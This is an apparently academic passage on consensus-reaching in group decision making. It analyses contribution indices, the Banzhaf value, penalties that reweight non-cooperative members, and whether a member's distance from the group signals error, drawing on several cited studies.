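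The order of expulsion can also affect the collective opinion. With ratings of 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the members at 0 and 1 both have negative indices. García-Lapresta's procedure expels both at once, which gives a collective opinion of 0.4. A group that expelled only the member with the lowest index in each round would start with the member at 1. The mean would then fall from 0.44 to 0.3, and the member at 0 would stay because their index would now be slightly positive. That member would have 4.4% of the influence, and the collective opinion would be 0.38. If the group expelled the member at 0 first, the member at 1 would have to leave in the next round.

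Using the median instead of the mean changes both examples. In the first group, the members at 0.5 and 1 leave together, so the member at 0.5 never has the highest index. In the second, the members at 0 and 1 both leave whatever the order. Martínez-Panero's *Consensus Perspectives* recounts that Francis Galton made a similar case for the median over the average, which he said gave "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". However, the median does not make the rule more lenient, since someone halfway between a bloc and an outlier is expelled sooner.

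### Rankings

García-Lapresta and David Pérez-Román extended the idea to members who rank the options instead of scoring them. Martínez-Panero describes both versions as voting methods that penalise disagreement through each member's "marginal contribution to consensus", and traces their use of distance to earlier work by Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford.

A ranking becomes a list of numbers if each option is scored by its position, with tied options sharing the average of the positions they occupy. If a comes first and b and c tie for second, the scores are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The distance between two rankings can then be the sum of the absolute differences between each option's scores, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 4 for three options.

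Suppose three members rank the options a, b, c and a fourth ranks them b, a, c. The average positions are 1.25, 1.75 and 3. Each of the three is 0.125 from this average, and the fourth member is 0.375 from it. Under the formula for M(I), the fourth member's index is −0.008, so the procedure expels a member who differs from the others only in swapping the top two options. With only three options, this swap alone is half of the maximum distance.

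### The Banzhaf value

García-Lapresta's index has the same form as the *Banzhaf value*, which the lawyer John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to measure power in weighted voting. The value applies to any situation in which each coalition S of members achieves some result v(S). A member's Banzhaf value is their average effect on that result over all coalitions of the others:

Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2^(n−1), summed over all coalitions S without i

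Suppose, for example, that a committee has three members with 2, 1 and 1 votes and needs 3 votes to pass a motion. Let v(S) be 1 if coalition S can pass the motion and 0 otherwise. The first member can join four coalitions: the empty one, the second member alone, the third member alone, or both. Joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one in every case but the first, so this member's value is 3/4. The second member changes the result only by joining the first member alone, and so has a value of 1/4, as does the third. The first member therefore has three times the power of either colleague with only twice the votes.

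In a vote like this, gaining a member never harms a coalition, but a new member can lower a coalition's level of agreement, so contribution indices can be negative.

### Three-way judgments

In *Measuring consensus and voter influence in ternary preferences*, Albano, García-Lapresta and colleagues apply this kind of average to members who rank the options and also class each one as acceptable, neutral or unacceptable. For every pair of options, they calculate two components of the distance between two members. The first compares the rankings. It is 0 if both members order the two options the same way, 1 if they order them in opposite ways, and 0.5 if only one of them considers the options tied. The second compares the classes, scored as 1, 0 and −1. It adds the difference between the members' scores on one option to the difference on the other, then divides by 4.

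Suppose one member ranks a above b and considers a acceptable and b neutral. Another ranks b above a and considers b acceptable and a unacceptable. The ranking component of their distance is 1, and the class component is (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. A constant λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the rankings count relative to the classes. With λ = 0.5, the distance is 0.875. With more than two options, the distance is the average over all pairs of options.

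The consensus in a coalition is 1 minus the average distance between its members, as in κ₂ with equal weights. A member's index is the average change in consensus when they join a coalition, taken over all coalitions of at least two other members. In an example from Albano and colleagues, two members agree completely and a third disagrees with them as much as possible. The only coalition the third member can join is the other two, whose consensus drops from 1 to 1/3, so the third member's index is −2/3. Each of the other two can join a pair with a consensus of 0 and raise it to 1/3, which gives them an index of 1/3.

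These three indices add up to zero, and a little algebra shows that this is true of every group. Let D_k be the average distance between the members other than k, and δ_k the average distance from k to them. When k joins a coalition of s members, consensus changes on average by 2(D_k − δ_k) / (s + 1), so

index of k = C × (D_k − δ_k)

The constant C depends only on the size of the group and is 0.58 for five members. The D_k and the δ_k have the same total across the group, so the indices sum to zero. When distance is the absolute difference between ratings, group A's indices are 0.010 for the member at 0.4, 0.082 for each member at 0.5, 0.058 for the member at 0.6 and −0.233 for the outlier. The members at 0.4 and 0.6 have very different indices even though they are equally far from the median.

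Because the indices add up to zero, they cannot serve as weights in an average. García-Lapresta's expulsion rule would not work with them either, because some members always have a negative index unless every index is zero. In group A, the rule would expel the member at 1.0, then those at 0.4 and 0.6, leaving only the two who agree exactly. Albano and colleagues use the index to detect outlying members and do not propose expelling them.

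The study tested the index on survey data from Italy, treating the 20 regions as members and ten urban problems, such as traffic and noise, as options. Lazio had the lowest index, at about −0.02, while four regions, including Piedmont and Tuscany, had indices from 0.007 to 0.011. To compare groups of different sizes, the study divides positive indices by the highest value found in simulations, about 0.028 for 20 members, and negative ones by the lowest possible value, about −0.2. This puts the four regions at 25% to 40% of the maximum and Lazio at 10% of the minimum, although Lazio's effect on consensus is about twice the largest effect among the four.

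A second data set covers the most important problems named by citizens of six Balkan countries from 2015 to 2023, excluding 2018. Kosovo's index was negative in every year, and Montenegro's was always positive. Because the indices add up to zero, at least one must be negative in any year unless all are zero. Kosovo's negative index shows that it was consistently further from the others, but does not necessarily mean it was far from them. Its standardised values were never much below −5%.

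### The cost of counting every coalition

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional member. A group of 20 has 1,048,555 coalitions of two or more members, and a group of 50 has more than a quadrillion. Albano and colleagues therefore estimate the index from a random sample of coalitions. For groups of 12, 14 and 16 members, they compared 10,000 estimates with the exact value and found no sign of bias. With 500 sampled coalitions, the calculation took 3.5 to 5 seconds for 100 members.

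However, the formula with D_k and δ_k gives the exact index from the distances between members, and a group of 100 has only 4,950 of these. The formula also shows that averaging over coalitions adds little. Removing member k from the full group of n lowers consensus by 2(D_k − δ_k) / n, or raises it if this number is negative, as it is for group A's outlier. This number is the index multiplied by a positive constant, so ranking members by how much consensus falls without them gives the same order as the average over every coalition and takes only one removal per member.

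The coalitions matter only if agreement is not an average of distances. Suppose group B's agreement were 1 minus the *largest* distance between two members. Removing any one person would change nothing, because the other nine would still include ratings of both 0.3 and 0.8. The index averaged over all coalitions of at least two others is −0.12 for each of the three dissenters and −0.004 for each of the seven majority members. A dissenter often breaks the unanimity of a coalition by joining it, whereas a majority member rarely does, since only four of the possible coalitions consist entirely of dissenters.

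## Penalties over successive rounds and the speed of agreement

A contribution index uses a single set of evaluations, so it gives the same weight to two members who are equally far from the group, even if one has just moved halfway towards it and the other has refused to move. In a consensus-reaching process, the moderator collects new evaluations in every round and can therefore lower the weight of members who stay far from the group or move further away.

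Such penalties are meant to prevent deadlock. In group A, with ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 and a threshold of 0.85, the moderator first advises the members at 0.4 and 1.0 to move. Suppose the member at 0.4 moves to 0.5 and the member at 1.0 refuses. The mean is then 0.62, and κ₁, the consensus degree calculated from distances to the collective opinion, is 0.848, just below the threshold. Only the member at 1.0 is further from the mean than the average distance, so the moderator has nobody else to advise. If that member keeps refusing, the degree stays at 0.848 until the last round.

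Now suppose the moderator cuts this member's weight to zero, either in the collective opinion alone (partial penalising) or in the consensus degree too (full penalising):

| Consensus degree | No penalty | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁, from the collective opinion | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.96 |
| Pairwise, with the smaller weight of each pair | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The evaluations are the same in all three columns. Even partial penalising raises κ₁ above the threshold, because the collective opinion falls to 0.525, much closer to the three members at 0.5. The pairwise degree does not use the collective opinion, so with partial penalising it can rise only if a member changes their evaluation.

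### Detecting blocs and individuals

In a group of fifty, a moderator cannot easily see who is holding out. Palomares and colleagues therefore use *fuzzy clustering*, which groups members by similarity but lets each belong partly to several clusters. In their simulation, a member's degree of membership in a cluster is inversely proportional to the member's distance from its centre. If three centres lie at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, a member at 0.60 belongs 22% to the first cluster, 44% to the second and 33% to the third. The program fixes one centre at the collective opinion and recalculates the others until the memberships settle.

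From the second round on, the program treats a cluster as a non-cooperative bloc if it meets three conditions:

- A cluster with nearly the same members existed in the previous round.
- Its centre is no closer to the collective opinion than before, and is not already almost on it.
- Members' total degree of membership in the cluster has risen, or their total membership in the cluster around the collective opinion has fallen.

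The search for individual outliers starts only once the consensus degree is fairly high, at 0.75 in the simulation. An outlier is a member whose degree of membership in every cluster is below 0.4 and who is either further than average from the collective opinion or moving away from it. So a member who is approaching the group can still count as non-cooperative if they started far away.

The penalty for members of a bloc and for outliers is the linear formula, applied to the weight they already have. Palomares, Martínez and Herrera, in *A Fuzzy Clustering Approach for Non-cooperative Behavior Detection in Consensus Reaching Processes*, a conference paper from 2013, write it as

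new weight = old weight × (1 − d / d_max)

where d_max is again the distance of the furthest member. If that member is among those penalised, their weight drops to zero at once. A member at 80% of the largest distance drops to 0.2, then to 0.04 if the program detects them again at the same relative distance, and then to 0.008. No later change of behaviour can raise the weight, because the formula only ever multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1.

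The conference version applies only the first two conditions to a bloc, then tests each of its members. Group B has seven members at 0.3 and three at 0.8. If nobody moves between the first two rounds and each bloc forms its own cluster, both blocs meet the conditions, since neither has come closer to the mean of 0.45. The program then penalises those members who are further from the mean than average or have moved away from it. The average distance is 0.21, so the three, at 0.35, lose their weight and the seven, at 0.15, keep theirs. The two blocs behaved identically, so the three are penalised only because their bloc is smaller. The 2014 version would penalise nobody in this case, because its third condition requires some change in the memberships.

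### The simulated commission

Palomares and colleagues ran their simulation of the Jaén commission, which had 50 members and four options, with no penalties, partial penalising and full penalising. After ten rounds, the consensus degree was 0.744 without penalties and 0.802 with partial penalising, so neither run reached the threshold of 0.85. With full penalising, the consensus degree reached 0.857 in round six.

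The conference paper prints the figures for each round without penalties and with full penalising:

| Round | No penalty | Full penalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.847 |
| 6 | 0.733 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.744 | – |

The program first detected a bloc at the end of round three, and the largest rise in the degree of consensus, 0.10, came between rounds four and five. Without penalties, the degree rose by less than 0.004 between those rounds. The penalty on the bloc also helped to trigger further penalties, because the higher degree passed 0.75, which started the search for individual outliers.

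The rise from 0.744 to 0.802 under partial penalising probably means that members' evaluations were actually closer together at the end of that run, since every pair of members still counted equally in the consensus degree. This plausibly happened because the collective opinion moved towards the members who were following advice, which gave them a nearer target.

The last step, to 0.857, is harder to interpret. Full and partial penalising produced about the same collective opinion, so the moderator's advice should have been similar too. Yet the run with full penalising passed 0.85 in six rounds, while the run with partial penalising had reached only 0.802 after ten. Most of that difference probably comes from giving less weight to the dissenters' disagreement. Recalculating the sixth-round consensus degree with every pair counted equally would show whether it does.

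The two papers also seem to share one simulation. The conference paper describes 41 students choosing a restaurant for their graduation dinner, while the other describes a commission of 50. Yet their consensus degrees with full penalising match to five decimal places in five of the six rounds. In the third round, the values are 0.69473 and 0.69743, which differ only in the order of two digits. Groups of different sizes are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

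The result also depends on how many clusters the program looks for. Four clusters, one for each option, worked well. With too many, the program penalised nearly everybody, and agreement came no faster than without penalties. With only two, the one free centre always drifted towards the collective opinion. Palomares and colleagues left an experiment with a real large group to future work.

### Higher agreement with nobody moving

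Group B shows how far a consensus degree can rise through weights alone. If s is again the joint influence share of the three members at 0.8, the seven are 0.5s from the collective opinion and the three are 0.5(1 − s) from it. Weighting these distances by influence gives

(1 − s) × 0.5s + s × 0.5(1 − s) = s(1 − s)

so the consensus degree is

κ₁ = 1 − s(1 − s)

With equal weights, s is 0.30 and κ₁ is 0.79. One pass of the exponential rule with θ = 5 cuts s to 0.136 and lifts κ₁ to 0.88, past a threshold of 0.85. Further passes raise it again:

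| Minority's share | Collective opinion | κ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (equal weights) | 0.450 | 0.79 |
| 13.6% (pass 1) | 0.368 | 0.88 |
| 6.5% (pass 2) | 0.332 | 0.94 |
| 4.1% (fixed point) | 0.321 | 0.96 |

If a moderator ran one pass per round and published only the last column, it would look like the record of a successful discussion.

A much milder penalty would also be enough. The degree reaches 0.85 when each dissenter has a weight of 0.53, which lowers s to 18.4%. To get the same degree with equal weights, all three dissenters would have to move from 0.80 to 0.66. The consensus degree is the same in both cases, although the dissenters change their evaluations only in the second.

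The formula is also symmetric, so agreement is 0.88 whether the three have 13.6% of the influence or 86.4%. Cutting the majority's share to 13.6% would therefore raise agreement just as much. Agreement is lowest, at 0.75, when the two blocs have equal influence.

How much a penalty can raise the consensus level depends on the measure. With the pairwise degree that Palomares and colleagues use, group B passes 0.85 once each dissenter's weight is below 0.46. But κ₂ cannot exceed 0.833 in this group even if the three dissenters have no weight, so someone would have to change their opinion for κ₂ to reach a threshold of 0.85.

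### Weights that can recover

Quesada and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the commission study, objected that the study's penalty ignores how members behaved in earlier rounds and never lets them regain weight. Their alternative sets each member's weight by how much of the moderator's advice the member accepts.

Each round starts with a *cooperation coefficient*. With four options, a member's preference table has 12 entries, and the moderator may advise changes to any of them. In the worked example, the coefficient is

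0.5 × (accepted / advised) + 0.5 × (1 − refused / 12)

A member who receives advice on one entry and refuses it scores 0.458. A member who receives advice on ten entries and accepts three scores 0.358. Members who receive no advice score 1. Advice counts as accepted if the member moves in the right direction by more than a small tolerance, so a member can get the full score by making a series of very small changes that each exceed it.

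Distance still affects this coefficient. A member who receives one piece of advice and refuses it scores 0.458, while a member who receives ten and refuses them all scores 0.083. Distant members tend to receive more advice, so stubborn members tend to score lower if they start further away.

The model then converts the coefficient into a *cooperation degree* between 0 and 1. In rounds two and three of the simulation, a coefficient of 0.2 or less gives a degree of 0, one of 0.5 or more gives 1, and the degree rises linearly in between. The standard becomes stricter from round four, as both limits rise, at first by 0.1 per round. A coefficient of 0.458 therefore gives a degree of 0.86 in round three, 0.53 in round four, 0.19 in round five and 0 in round six.

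A *uninorm* combines the new degree with the member's previous weight. It is a function U that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third. The order of the two inputs does not matter, raising either one never lowers the result, and three or more numbers give the same result however they are grouped. It also has a neutral element g, a value that leaves the other input unchanged, so U(a, g) = a. Quesada and colleagues set g at 0.5 and use

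U(a, b) = 2ab, if both are at most 0.5

U(a, b) = 2(a + b − ab − 0.5), if both are at least 0.5

U(a, b) = (a + b) / 2, if they are on opposite sides of 0.5

Two good scores reinforce each other upwards, and two bad ones downwards. For example, 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.92, whereas 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.04. Everyone starts with a weight of 0.5. The worked example follows two members, with weights cut to two decimals:

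| Round | Member 1: degree | Member 1: weight | Member 2: degree | Member 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Member 2 has almost no weight in round three but ten times as much one round later, and by the end its weight nearly equals member 1's. A weight of zero recovers just as quickly, rising to 0.5 after one fully cooperative round and to 1 after another.

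This function is not strictly a uninorm, because the averaging in the third line breaks the grouping condition. Combining 0.9 with 0.6 and then the result with 0.4 gives 0.66, but combining 0.4 with 0.9 and then the result with 0.6 gives 0.72. The order of events therefore affects the final weight. If member 2 had shown the same five degrees in reverse, with the good rounds first, the final weight would have been 0.37 instead of 0.83. Giving recent behaviour more influence may be reasonable, but a true uninorm would give the same weight in both cases.

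### The cooperative member who started far away

The test case was a simulated university panel of 30 members choosing among four charitable projects, again with a threshold of 0.85. Of the 30, 22 followed all advice and eight behaved in mixed ways. Quesada and colleagues compared their model with the earlier distance penalty and with no penalty:

| Round | No penalty | Distance penalty | Behavioural penalty |
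|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| 6 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| 7 | 0.852 | 0.853 | – |

The panel reached the threshold in seven rounds both without a penalty and with the distance penalty, and in six with the behavioural penalty. This one-round difference depends on the threshold, as all three versions would have finished in round five with a threshold of 0.80.

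The distance penalty had enabled the commission to reach consensus, but it made almost no difference for this panel, probably because most members were willing to change their opinions anyway. The commission's results suggest that penalties raise the consensus degree most when a sizeable bloc refuses to change its opinions, which is also when they remove the most disagreement from the calculation.

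The weights of three members show what the distance penalty does to individuals:

| Member | Penalty | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e22, accepts all advice | Distance | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Behavioural | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e23, refuses most advice | Distance | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0 |
| | Behavioural | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| e24, cooperates from round 3 | Distance | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
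| | Behavioural | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Member e22 followed all of the moderator's advice but started far from the group. The distance penalty cut e22's weight from 1 to 0.17 in round two and then to about 0.10, where it stayed. In round two, e22 had less than half the weight of e23, who was refusing most of the advice. The penalty was meant to discourage non-cooperation, but it reduced e22's weight more than e23's because of e22's starting position.

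Quesada and colleagues write that e24 decided to cooperate after realising that the group was ignoring her opinions. The simulation cannot support this explanation, because it assigned the members their patterns of behaviour. With the distance penalty, e24 also cooperated from round three, although nothing she did could restore her weight. The experiment therefore does not show whether real people give way, hold their position or leave when they lose influence. Their response would greatly affect how fast a real group agreed.

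The behavioural model also applies its weights to the consensus degree. For members with weights a and b, the pair's weight is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If a is 1, this equals 1 for any b above zero, but the model sets it to 0 when b is zero. Disagreement between a fully cooperative member and e23 therefore counts in full while e23 has a weight of 0.22, but stops counting when that weight reaches zero in round four. The model's lead over the version without penalties grew from 0.004 in round three to 0.014 in round four, so this sudden change may partly explain why the model needed one fewer round.

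### Later schemes

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A novel consensus model for multi-attribute large-scale group decision making*, measure how far members move rather than how many pieces of advice they accept. They sort the members into clusters and treat each cluster as one participant. A cluster's cooperative index is its total movement towards the group's evaluation, divided by its original distance from that evaluation. The non-cooperative index is the same ratio for movement away. In one example, a cluster starts at a total distance of 0.32. It moves closer on two of its ratings, by a total of 0.11, and further away on two others, by a total of 0.16. Its cooperative index is therefore 0.34 and its non-cooperative index is 0.50.

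The model uses a uninorm to combine the cooperative index with 1 minus the non-cooperative index, then multiplies the cluster's weight by the result. In a second version, the uninorm's neutral element rises with the weight a cluster already has, from 0.5 for a cluster with almost no weight towards 1 for one with nearly all of it. Influential clusters therefore have to cooperate more to avoid a penalty. Shi and colleagues argue that these clusters can do the most damage if they turn against the consensus.

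The test simulated a decision about a new subway line in Tianjin, with 30 people in five clusters and a consensus threshold of 0.9. With penalties, the group reached the threshold in six rounds when the neutral element was fixed and in five when it rose. Without penalties, the group was still far from the threshold after six rounds.

Here it is possible to separate movement from reweighting, because the published example uses the same evaluations for all three versions in the first two rounds:

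| | Original weights | Fixed neutral element | Rising neutral element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the process | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Round 1 | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.793 |
| Round 2 | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.832 |

The differences within each row come entirely from the weights. In round one, the clusters' movement raised the consensus degree by 0.008, and the new weights in the last column added 0.026. Reweighting therefore accounted for about three quarters of the apparent progress. By round two, the clusters had moved further and reweighting's share had fallen to 40%.

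The changes in influence were large. In the first round of the version with a rising neutral element, the share held by a cluster of ten of the 30 people fell from 33% to 14%. The share of another cluster, with five people, rose from 17% to 37% and then fell to 15%. If the group had stopped a round earlier or later, different people would have had the most influence on the result.

Shi and colleagues also ran 10,000 one-round simulations for each of several sizes of cluster movement. The fixed penalty gave a higher consensus degree than no penalty in 74% to 89% of them. Of the simulations where it did, 62% to 70% reached a still higher degree with the rising penalty. The subway result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the clusters' movements were random numbers, so the simulations test whether reweighting raises the measured consensus degree, not whether it leads anyone to compromise.

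In other schemes, the members judge each other's cooperation instead of leaving this to the moderator. *Managing non-cooperative behaviors in consensus reaching processes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them, including a self-management mechanism by Dong and colleagues in which members score one another on several criteria and the scores determine their weights. Dong and colleagues later extended it to large groups. The review also covers a model by Li and colleagues that weights members in proportion to their degree of cooperation.

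Liu and colleagues build on mutual scoring and want non-cooperation to cost more in later rounds, when it poses a greater threat to consensus. If y is the score a member receives from the others and n is the number of the round, the adjusted score is

(y − y^(2n)) / [(2n − 1)(1 − y)]

A member's adjusted score equals the original score, y, in round one and shrinks as the round number, n, grows. Since this happens to every member and the model later divides each weight by the total, relative influence depends on the ratios between adjusted scores. In a group of five with an average score of 0.25, suppose two members score 0.25 and 0.20. The ratio between their adjusted scores is 1.25 in round one, 1.32 in round two and 1.33 in round five. The function hardly changes their relative influence after round two, so any heavier penalty has to come mainly from lower scores.

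The model lowers those scores for seven kinds of behaviour:

| Name in the model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Negative cooperative attitude | Refusing too much of the advice |
| Low reliability | Refusing much more than in earlier rounds |
| Lack of cooperative ability | Moving much less than advised |
| Low professional level | Being too far from the group's average |
| Lack of fairness | Ranking the group's favourite option far lower than the group does |
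| Over-collaboration | Moving past the recommended value on many entries |
| Conspiracy | Moving in the opposite direction on many entries |

Most of these depend on how a member responds to advice, but "low professional level" depends only on distance. Liu and colleagues infer serious problems of competence from a persistently large distance. A member like e22, who accepts every piece of advice but starts far from the group, could therefore still lose weight in this model.

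## Whether distance signals error or manipulation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' model marks members down for a "low professional level" because they are far from the average, which assumes that distance is evidence of poor judgement. This can be true if the question has a correct answer, members err independently, and some make larger mistakes than others. Good judges' answers are then close to the correct answer, and therefore to one another, while bad judges' answers are more spread out.

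### From distance to error

Let z be the correct answer and e_i = x_i − z the error of member i. For two members,

(x_i − x_k)² = e_i² + e_k² − 2 e_i e_k

If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the last term also averages out to zero. A member's expected squared distance from the others is then the member's own expected squared error plus the group's average squared error. The group's average is the same for everyone, so the members furthest from the others tend to be the least accurate.

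Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, prove a general version of this result. They call it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. *Truth discovery* is the use of statistical methods to find correct answers from many unreliable sources, such as people paid to label images online.

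In their example, five simulated workers each answer four numerical questions. The errors printed in the paper do not match the workers' answers, so this table recalculates them:

| Worker | Mean squared error | Mean squared distance from the others | Error estimated from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.39 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 2.01 |
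| 5 | 1.82 | 3.22 | 1.92 |

The last column estimates each worker's error from the answers alone. The average distance, 2.60, should be about twice the average error, so each estimate is the worker's distance minus half that average (1.30). The estimates are highest for workers 4 and 5, who are in fact the worst. Weighting each worker by 1 divided by the estimated error also brings the combined answers closer to the truth, with a mean squared error of 0.26 instead of 0.36 for the plain mean.

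The same calculation fails for group A, which has only one question and ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6, so the member who gave that rating has an estimated error of zero and would get all the weight. Anyone can be close to the mean on one question by luck. Worker 1's good score is some evidence of skill because it covers four questions.

### When the plain mean is best, and when it is not

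If all members are equally accurate and their errors follow a normal distribution, no unbiased way of combining their answers is more accurate than the plain mean. The members' distances from the mean are statistically independent of the mean's error, so they can't be used to improve it. A distant member has made a larger random error than usual, and that error helps to balance errors on the other side.

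Reducing the influence of distant members then makes the result slightly worse. If five members each have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the error is 0.045 for their mean and 0.054 for their median.

With unequal accuracy, the plain mean is no longer best. Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, start from the standard result that independent, unbiased members should have weights proportional to 1/σ_i², where σ_i is member i's typical error. If four members have a typical error of 0.1 and a fifth has one of 0.4, the fifth should have only 1.5% of the influence:

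| Influence shares | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.089 |
| Less accurate member at 5%, others equal | 0.052 |
| Less accurate member at 1.5%, others equal | 0.050 |
| One of the accurate members at 5%, others equal | 0.104 |

Klein and Sprenger prove that the result is at least as accurate as the plain mean if every member's share lies between an equal share and the ideal one. Here, the fifth member can have any share from 1.5% to 20%, with the rest divided equally among the others. But penalising the wrong member, as in the last row, gives a less accurate result than equal weights.

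Mild down-weighting therefore seems to protect the group against an inaccurate member while adding little error if there isn't one. If all five members had a typical error of 0.1, cutting one member's weight to 5% of the total, without regard to their answer, would raise the group's typical error only from 0.045 to 0.048. If the fifth member is much less accurate than the others, the same cut lowers it from 0.089 to 0.052.

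A group rarely knows in advance who is less accurate, but a very large distance can be strong evidence even on a single question. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of being careless on this question. Careless members have a typical error of 0.4 and the others one of 0.1. The combined distribution of errors is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that it produces very large errors more often than a normal distribution does. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a member at a certain distance from the correct answer was careless, and averaging 1/σ² over the two possibilities gives the appropriate weight:

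| Distance | Probability of carelessness | Appropriate weight | exp(−5d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With these weights, based on distance from the estimate itself, group A's collective opinion is about 0.51, and the member at 1.0 has less than 2% of the influence. So there is a good statistical case for discounting such an outlier if carelessness is the only plausible explanation for it.

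The case for reducing the weight of moderately distant opinions is much weaker. The appropriate weight hardly falls until a member is two typical errors away, whereas the exponential weight falls steeply from the start. A rule that reduces weight only beyond a set tolerance comes closer to the appropriate curve. The right tolerance depends on how much careful members usually differ, which a group can learn only from past decisions.

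### Shared errors and informed minorities

If members share a bias, the last term in the formula for squared distance no longer averages out to zero. Let b_i be member i's average error and b the group's average error. Meir and colleagues' full result for a single number is

expected squared distance = member's squared error + group's average squared error − 2 b_i b

When a member is wrong in the same direction as the group, the product b_i b is positive, which reduces that member's distance. A member who avoids the group's mistake does not get this reduction.

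In Group B, for example, seven members rate the proposal at 0.3 because they all relied on the same outdated report, while three have seen newer data and rate it at 0.8. If the correct rating is 0.75, the three are off by 0.05 and the seven by 0.45. Yet the mean squared distance from the other members is 0.19 for each of the three and 0.08 for each of the seven.

Down-weighting then makes the group's error larger. The plain mean of 0.45 is 0.30 too low. One pass of the exponential rule with θ = 5 raises the error to 0.38, and repeating the calculation until it settles raises it to 0.43. If the seven identical ratings all come from one report, they are weaker evidence than they would seem to someone who did not know their source. They count as one estimate, and if the other three ratings are independent, the group has four independent estimates with a mean of 0.675.

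Without assumptions about bias, Meir and colleagues prove only that a member whose mean squared error is more than nine times the average has a larger expected distance than a member whose error is below average. No smaller factor would be enough. To see why, suppose most members are 1 point too high. A member who is 3 points too high and a member who is 1 point too low are both 2 points from them, although the first member's squared error is nine times the second's.

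Klein and Sprenger also find that if all members have the same bias, the advantage of weighting by expertise stays the same, because no weights can remove an error that everybody shares. If biases differ, giving more weight to less biased members helps. (The inequality in the printed condition for this result is reversed.) Weighting also remains better than the plain mean if the more heavily weighted members are less correlated with the others.

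Weighting by distance tends to give the most weight to members whose answers resemble the others', but this resemblance may come from shared training, a shared source or a conversation before the meeting. Some truth-discovery methods address this by analysing which workers' answers vary together. This can sometimes expose collusion, but the methods need answers to many questions.

### Evidence from diagnoses, forecasts and quizzes

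Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested whether agreement with others predicts accuracy in yes-or-no questions with known answers. They defined a person's similarity as the average percentage of cases on which that person agrees with each of the others. If someone is right with probability p_i and another person is right with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability

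p_i p + (1 − p_i)(1 − p)

Similarity to other people's opinions is a sign of accuracy only if those people are right more often than not. If another person is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. If the other person is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 44% and 48%, so the less accurate person looks better.

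This condition held in all four data sets, and the more similar people were also more accurate:

| Task | Participants | Cases | Correlation of similarity with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer on images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

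These are rank correlations, for which 1 means the two orders match perfectly. Kurvers and colleagues also selected people by their similarity on some cases and checked their accuracy on different ones. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers reliably. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were more accurate if their members tended to agree.

This is strong evidence that people who often disagree with their colleagues are worse judges on average, at least in these tasks. But it does not show that they are wrong whenever they disagree. The researchers separated "kind" cases, where the majority was right, from "wicked" cases, where it was wrong. Similarity was associated with accuracy only in the kind cases, and selecting people by similarity did not find those who could solve the wicked ones.

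Most consensus models measure distance on the question the group is deciding. The findings of Kurvers and colleagues better support setting a member's weight from earlier questions and keeping it the same whether or not the member dissents on the current one. The radiologists and dermatologists in their study also made their diagnoses separately, whereas members in the later rounds of a consensus-reaching process have seen the collective opinion and may have moved towards it. Closeness in those rounds is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy.

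Truth-discovery algorithms also use many questions. Like the circular consensus models, a common type alternates between estimating the answers and reweighting the sources by their distance from the estimates, but a source's weight on one question partly reflects its performance on others. Meir and colleagues' method instead uses each worker's average distance from the other workers. They found that this method and its iterative versions outperformed both other simple rules and specialised algorithms on real and synthetic data.

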